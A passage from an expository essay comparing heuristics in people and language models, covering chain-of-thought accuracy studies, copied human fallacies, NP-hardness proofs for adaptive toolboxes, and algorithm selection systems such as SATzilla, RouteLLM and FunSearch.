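Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how well a step addresses the remaining error, and γ is how far the step moves the answer. Suppose the error is 10, γ is 0.5, and there is no noise. A well-aimed step with α = 1 cuts the error to 5, but a misdirected one with α = −0.5 raises it to 12.5. The formula applies to any reasoner, but it doesn't identify which tasks produce misdirected steps. The human findings would be useful if they could identify those tasks.

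### A cause that people do not have

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in 16 models, using nine datasets in which the model has to infer a pattern from a few examples. Direct answers were right more often, by 5.1 percentage points on average.

Part of the harm came from the reasoning's position between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number instead of reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. When they put the model's reasoning before the examples, accuracy improved considerably but stayed below that of direct answers.

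In the letter-string task, the model's reasoning puts the same distance between the examples and the answer, so some of the harm there may be unrelated to its cause in people. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because reasoning also separated the facts from the choice in the apartment task, where it mostly helped.

The rest of the evidence matches the human results better. The models were worse at stating the pattern than at applying a pattern they had been given. On one dataset, they inferred and applied the correct pattern in 5.3% of cases, yet their answers were right in 16.7%. Like people with the letter strings, they sometimes used a pattern they couldn't put into words.

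Models trained to reason at length did not clearly overcome the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, averaged 26.5% without reasoning. Reasoning did no harm in this pair, but it used about 13 times as many tokens.

### Newer models

By the time Liu and colleagues presented their work at the ICML conference in July 2025, stronger reasoning models had replaced most of the models they tested. No published study seems to have repeated the six tasks on 2026 models, but several have tested reasoning on related tasks.

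Reasoning can still make a current model less accurate. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, given four examples of each task with letters and strings, was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma4-31B did equally well with and without reasoning on four similar tasks.

Results for images are mixed. According to *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), accuracy on visual questions first rises and then levels off or falls as reasoning gets longer, and misreading the image is a likely cause. However, *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that reasoning helped every tested model solve visual puzzles, with the largest gains on puzzles about a single attribute. A single attribute is probably easy to put into words, unlike the details of a face, so the result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' account. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026),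 reasoning lowered the average accuracy of 12 models at judging whether a silhouette is symmetrical, but the drop may be due to chance.

Reasoning also does harm that the six tasks would not have predicted. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe. The link may arise because hard questions prompt longer reasoning, but limiting the reasoning also reduced the problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason scored 54.1% on LogiQA2, a test of logic, while models that answer more directly scored 58.4%. The results for contradictions would have suggested that reasoning is safe on logic tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning sometimes led a model to abandon a correct first answer to an everyday physics question, although the water-glass task had shown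 no clear harm.

An engineer can therefore use the human findings to choose which tasks to test first. Those findings don't show that reasoning is safe on the remaining tasks, and a quick test of the actual model with and without reasoning gives better evidence than an analogy with people.

### Shared limits and copied habits

So far, we have considered two possible explanations for a resemblance between people and models, a shared limit and coincidence. A third is that a model can pick up human errors from the text it learned from, because people wrote it.

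In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) distinguish instrumental heuristics, which a system uses to match its effort to its resources, from heuristics absorbed by imitation. They start with Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely. Many people choose it anyway because it matches the description.

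GPT-4-Turbo never made this mistake in 100 trials, even when the researchers changed Linda's name. They then showed it a paragraph about a hobby and asked whether the writer was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and enjoy the hobby. It chose the second option 73% of the time. When they asked which of the two people had written the paragraph, it chose the second 96% of the time, though in some of those trials it may have taken the question to mean who would be more likely to write such a paragraph. The model corrected itself after a reminder that anyone who fits the second option also fits the first. It could therefore apply the rule, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain the error.

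To study an instrumental heuristic, Mukherjee and Chang used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. With a fraction of 0.9, nobody should pick a number above 90. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick one above 81, and after n rounds of reasoning the highest sensible number is 100 × 0.9ⁿ. If the reasoning never stops, only 0 remains. Mukherjee and Chang told the models to reason for an exact number of rounds against copies of themselves. After 26 rounds the limit is about 6.5, but GPT-4 picked 1.0 on average and GPT-4-Turbo picked 4.35. GPT-4, which can handle less text at once, picked numbers near 0 more often. The researchers conclude that models fall back on 0 when the calculation becomes too demanding.

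The evidence for this is weak. Both models had room to write out the whole calculation, and telling them so made no consistent difference. The two models also differ in other ways. Mukherjee and Chang themselves think the models learned the answer 0 from textbook explanations of the game. If so, the models copied that answer too, though not from the way people play.

### Strategic behaviour in people and models

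Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, takes up this kind of copying. He describes a person's choice in a game as

human choice = textbook solution + δ

where δ is the deviation that comes from limited thinking. In the number game, people usually reason for only one or two rounds, even with plenty of time and paper. Teo argues that a language model has no such deviation in well-known games because it retrieves the solution from its training text. In an unfamiliar game it would have to compute, and its errors would then depend on its own limits, such as how much computation it can use.

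Teo's own review of 15 studies doesn't fully support this. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. The model may have copied something from its training other than how people behave, such as what they approve of.

He proposes several tests to tell the two kinds of deviation apart, but has not yet run them. One is to reword the game, which he expects to change a model's retrieved answers and leave people's deviations the same. But people also respond to wording, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the two disease programmes showed. As with the lamp puzzles, changing the penalty for computation would be a more direct test, because we wouldn't expect a copied habit to change with it.

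### Why a copied heuristic may serve no purpose

People can judge Linda by resemblance more quickly than they can work out probabilities. A language model that answers with a single number does about the same amount of arithmetic whichever option it picks, so committing the conjunction fallacy doesn't reduce its computation.

The model may make the error anyway, because its initial training rewards it for predicting what people write. Suppose people answer some kind of question wrongly in seven out of ten texts. A model that predicts such texts perfectly will also answer wrongly seven times in ten, even if it could easily work out the right answer.

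The habit can still be useful for a different purpose, such as predicting how a customer will react. It may also not come only from copying. Mukherjee and Chang point out that neural networks weigh words partly by how they relate to one another, which could lead them to judge by resemblance even if the training text contained no such errors.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove copied habits. In Apsel and Jones's experiments, it reduced stereotypes in some models but left the associations of "cause" and "restore" in place. An engineer can, though, train out a habit that saves no computation without making the model slower. Removing a heuristic that does save computation requires a longer procedure every time the model makes that kind of decision.

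## Choosing which heuristic to use

Take-the-best, tallying and the recency rule each do well in some environments and badly in others, so an agent that knows all of them still has to pick one. Gigerenzer's group describes the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of heuristics with some way of choosing the one that fits. Each heuristic is quick to use, but several researchers object that building a toolbox that fits its environment may take more computation than any brain or machine could perform.

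### The toolbox as a formal problem

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, gave the first proof of this kind, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, extended it. They treat an environment as a list of situations. In each situation certain events are present or absent, such as a stranger's smile or a famous name in a tennis match, and some actions are satisfactory while others aren't. Every heuristic is a fast-and-frugal tree, like those that Chen and colleagues used to find software defects. One more tree, the selector, uses its own questions to pick the heuristic. The toolbox's score is

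fit = situations where it picks a satisfactory action / all situations

The task is to find a toolbox that reaches a minimum fit without exceeding a set number of heuristics or a set length for each heuristic. An action only has to be satisfactory, not optimal, and the minimum fit can be well below 100%.

Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, proved that applying a finished toolbox is fast. She also found that the model's trees can represent eight of the ten heuristics on a list by Gigerenzer, but not tallying or a rule based on how easily an option comes to mind.

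### What NP-hardness means

The number of possible toolboxes grows more than exponentially with the number of events, but this alone doesn't make the search hard. A computer can alphabetize twenty names almost instantly because it doesn't have to try all of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For a problem with 60 items, n³ is 216,000 steps, which a computer running a billion steps a second finishes in less than a millisecond. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 37 years, and adding ten items would multiply that time by 1,024.

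The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and the results below depend on that assumption.

Researchers prove that a new problem is NP-hard by translating a known hard problem into it. The proof for toolboxes uses the problem of choosing a few points in a network so that every other point is next to one of them. For example, a council that can afford two fire stations might need to place them among six towns in a row, A to F, so that every town either has a station or is next to a town that has one.

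In a simplified version of the translation, each town becomes a situation whose events are the names of that town and its neighbours, so the situation for C contains B, C and D. The satisfactory action is "go" in all of these situations and "wait" in one extra situation with no events. A tree with two questions, each about whether one event is present, must choose "go" for all six towns. Asking about B and then E works, and the stations should be placed in those same two towns. A fast method for finding trees would therefore also be a fast method for placing stations, even on a map with thousands of towns, and no such method is known.

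### What the proofs rule out

Finding a good enough toolbox remains NP-hard even if the toolbox has only one heuristic and the selector has nothing to choose between. It is also NP-hard if each heuristic always takes one fixed action, so that only the selector matters.

A guarantee that a good toolbox exists doesn't help either. Suppose a fast method always found a good toolbox when there was one. We could run it on any environment and quickly check the result. If the check failed, we would know that no good toolbox existed, so the method would also solve the original problem. Rich and colleagues conclude that the conditions that make simple rules accurate don't make them easy to find.

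In the worst case, a small change to the environment requires an agent to rebuild its entire toolbox, even if the toolbox worked before. If a fast method could always repair a toolbox after a change to one event, situation or action, we could start from an almost empty environment, add one item at a time, and quickly build a toolbox for the whole environment, which is impossible if that task is intractable. An agent that improves its toolbox only in small steps can also get stuck.

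The proof covers any minimum fit above zero, but Sweers points out that a toolbox with a single fixed action can meet a low minimum in some environments. For example, if there are two actions and exactly one is right in each situation, always taking the one that is right more often succeeds at least half the time.

She also found that the problem becomes tractable when there are both few cues and few actions, because a computer can then list every toolbox and test each one. Five yes-or-no cues, for example, allow only 32 different situations. Limiting the size of the toolbox and lowering the standard don't make the problem tractable, even together. Many cues are manageable if they fall into a few groups whose members always agree, so 30 cues in five such groups count as five. Cues that agree only 90% of the time don't meet this condition.

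### The best order for take-the-best

Take-the-best raises a smaller version of the problem, because its accuracy depends on the order of its cues. Schmitt and Martignon, who proved that finding the best order is NP-complete, also compared ordering by validity with the greedy method, which ranks each later cue only on the pairs still undecided. This invented example has five pairs of cities:

| Pairs | Cue A | Cue B | Cue C |
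|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | No difference | Wrong | Right |
| 4 and 5 | No difference | No difference | Right |
| Validity | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Ordering the cues by validity gives A, B, C, which gets pair 3 wrong. The greedy method puts C second because C is right on all three pairs that A leaves undecided, and the resulting order gets every pair right. Schmitt and Martignon proved that the greedy method always finds a perfect order if one exists. If none exists, its number of errors can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of cues.

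Counting correct answers instead of errors makes the guarantees look better. For example, another of their methods, which adjusts the direction of each cue, always gets at least half as many pairs right as the best possible rule. Tossing a coin also meets that standard on average, because it gets half of all pairs right.

Small changes to a problem can greatly affect how well a heuristic is guaranteed to perform. In *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019) tried to infer which product features matter most to a shopper from her choices. Useful approximation guarantees were possible because every product had the same number of features. Their method, which tries many partly random feature orders, predicted people's choices of tablet computers better than a greedy method did.

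These results have limited practical importance. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all. The order that best fits old cases may also not be the best for predicting new ones. In most of Şimşek and Buckmann's datasets, the greedy order predicted new cases less accurately than ordering by validity.

### Learning, evolution and culture

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, propose that people learn which strategy to use from its results. Each strategy i has an expectancy qᵢ, and a person picks it with probability

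qᵢ / sum of all the expectancies

After each use, the model adds what the strategy earned to its expectancy. Suppose take-the-best and tallying both start at 10. After 20 uses each, take-the-best has earned 16 points and tallying 12. The chance of picking take-the-best is then 26/48, or about 54%, so learning can be slow when strategies earn similar amounts. People can still adapt within minutes. Participants learned to rely on a simple rule when a single attribute determined which investment was better.

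This kind of learning finds the strategy that works best on average, but another may work better on some problems. Suppose rule A is right on 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while rule B is right on 60% and 80%. With equal numbers of each, both rules average 70%, but an agent that can recognise the type of problem and use the better rule for it gets 85%. *Model-Based Strategy Selection Learning* (2015) therefore proposes that people use a problem's features to predict how accurate and how fast each strategy will be. Lieder and Griffiths later reported four experiments that supported this account.

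Both theories explain how people choose among a few strategies they already have, but that choice isn't the NP-hard part. Someone still has to build the strategies and find out which features matter, and 20 yes-or-no features allow over a million combinations.

Lieder and Griffiths, replying to Simon's objection, suggest that evolution may have already done the work of finding good heuristics. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) answer that this only moves the difficulty to evolution, and prove that finding a good design for a resource-rational mind is also NP-hard. A mind that searches every option for the highest expected utility is easy to design because a short program describes it, but that program would take far too long to run, and a mind that decides quickly is hard to find.

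Random mutation doesn't avoid the limit, since computer scientists generally believe that random search cannot make NP-hard problems tractable. The limit also applies to culture. Evolution could have succeeded by luck, but Rich and colleagues compare that explanation to attributing 100 tails in a row to chance without checking the coin. They suspect that evolution solved only part of the problem and left people able to assemble their own strategies.

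Rich and colleagues identify a gap in the theory but do not refute it. Their proofs cover every environment the model allows, and our ancestors lived in only some of them. Rich and colleagues accept this and want defenders of the toolbox to specify what made those environments easier.

### Does approximation answer the proof?

The toolbox proofs already allow for the rough answers that people and machines routinely accept for hard problems, because they require only satisfactory actions in some share of situations. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* reaches a similar result for an agent that has to interpret a signal before acting. If the agent must do reasonably well after every possible signal, doing any better than ignoring the signal is intractable, even when only two signals are possible. If it only has to do well most of the time and the number of possible signals is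 limited, simulated samples are enough.

Approximation therefore helps mainly when the agent may also fail in some cases. A worst-case proof rules out a method that is both fast and reliable on every problem, but a method can still do well on the problems that come up in practice. Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023) makes this distinction, and its title is a warning against treating NP-hard problems as solved because programs handle many of them.

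Calling a method approximate also doesn't explain why it works. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that theorists who find a problem intractable should revise their description of it rather than simply say that people solve it with heuristics. For example, researchers can test a claim that people find good toolboxes wherever cues fall into a few groups.

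Schulz and colleagues had a program learn take-the-best's cue order by trying random orders and keeping the successful ones. As they required more accurate orders and tested each one on more data, the number of attempts grew at least exponentially, while accuracy rose by at most 20%. An agent that settled for a fairly good order would have saved most of that effort.

### Programs that choose a solver

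In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the same kind of choice for software and named it the algorithm selection problem. For a problem x with measurable features f(x), the designer wants a selection rule S that gives the highest average value of

performance of algorithm S(f(x)) on problem x

over the problems the program will meet. S has the same job as the selector in a toolbox, but it only has to work well on average.

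The best-known example is SATzilla, which Xu, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown developed for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Solving SAT means finding values of true and false for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. SAT is NP-complete, and Rich and colleagues used it in one of their proofs. Different solvers are fast on different formulas, so SATzilla contains several. To prepare it, its designers run every solver on a large set of formulas and fit models that predict each solver's running time from features such as the number of conditions per variable. Given a new formula, SATzilla first tries one or two solvers briefly in case the formula is easy. It then computes the features and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time.

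SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, and three golds and two silvers in 2009. Its developers later tested a new version on industrial formulas from the 2011 competition, where it solved about 75%, compared with 72% for the best single solver. A perfect selector, which always picked the fastest of the competing solvers, would have solved about 85%, so SATzilla achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the best single solver. On randomly generated formulas, it came much closer to perfect selection.

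Its success doesn't conflict with the proofs. SATzilla can fail badly on a formula unlike those in its training set, and nobody guarantees otherwise.

A machine can also avoid choosing by running several solvers at once, which a person can't easily do with two ways of thinking. Suppose one solver takes 10 seconds to solve a given formula and the others take 1,000. Running two solvers side by side until one finishes uses 20 seconds of processor time, and running 20 uses 200. A selector that needs 5 seconds to compute features and is right 90% of the time uses 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 114 seconds on average, which is less than running all 20 solvers but more than running two.

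SATzilla's method resembles Lieder and Griffiths's model of how people choose strategies, because the psychologists borrowed from computer science. Their 2014 paper with colleagues, *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, tested whether people choose sensibly between two ways of sorting a list.

### Routing questions and writing new rules

Companies now face Rice's problem with language models, since a large model gives better answers to some questions but costs more for all of them. RouteLLM, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts from the question whether a cheaper model's answer will be good enough. On a test of conversation, the smaller model Mixtral alone scored about 90% of what GPT-4 did. RouteLLM raised this to 95% by sending 26% of the questions to GPT-4, or 14% when it had more training data. It therefore closed only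 about half of the gap between the two models.

The router's performance also depended on how closely its training data resembled the test questions. When trained only on ordinary chats, it did little better than random choice on a test of academic knowledge, but it improved after the researchers added questions of that kind to the training data.

Language models can also add new heuristics to the collection. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, searched for rules for packing items into as few bins as possible as the items arrive. A standard human-designed rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. FunSearch has a language model write short programs that score the bins, tests each program, and gives the best ones back to the model as examples for its next attempts. In tests with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more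 bins than the theoretical minimum, while the rule FunSearch found used 0.03% more.

Rules written this way may work well only on a few kinds of problem. In 2025 Sim, Renau and Hart tested several of them on a much wider range of packing problems and found that most did not generalise well, while the simple standard rules did. A rule that works best on one kind of problem is still useful, but using it requires a way to recognise that kind of problem.

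### Paying for selection once

A designer can search for a good selector before a product goes on sale and then copy it to every machine. If the search costs C and the selector saves g on each decision, the search pays off when

N × g > C

where N is the number of decisions that use the result. Suppose a search takes 1,000 hours of processor time, or 3.6 million seconds, and saves half a second per decision. It pays off after 7.2 million decisions. A person who made 100 such decisions a day would need 197 years, while 10,000 machines making 1,000 a day each would need about 17 hours. Google used this advantage with AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to computers. The company reported in 2025 that the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average, a small gain that is worth a lot because it applies to so many machines.

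The advantage shrinks when the environment changes, because N then includes only the decisions made before the selector goes out of date. In the example, the designer would lose money if conditions changed every few hours and each change required a new search. Repairing the old selector may be quicker than starting again, but the proof about small changes shows that this is not guaranteed.

Extra processors can speed up a search but can't supply information that doesn't exist yet. SATzilla's designers can produce new training data at any time by running their solvers on more formulas. A flu forecaster has to wait a week for each new figure, however many computers she has. Model routers are in between, because a new language model makes their records incomplete, but a company can quickly test that model on old questions.

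Opponents can deliberately make a selector outdated. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that simple rules may do especially well against opponents, because an opponent's behaviour is so uncertain. They quote the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who doubts that such rules work against competitors: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." A fraudster can also exploit a fixed selector by learning which payments get only a quick check and making his own look like them.

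Copying also spreads mistakes. People who learn separately make different mistakes, so a change in the environment is less likely to make them all fail at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that reasons at length. The router broke down on the first day, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

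When conditions change, a designer can choose a new heuristic based on recent results, as Google's forecasting system did when it picked programs by their record over the previous six weeks. This works only if conditions stay the same for longer than it takes to collect the results. Otherwise, past results can't show which heuristic fits now, and the designer may do better with a single heuristic that works tolerably in most conditions.
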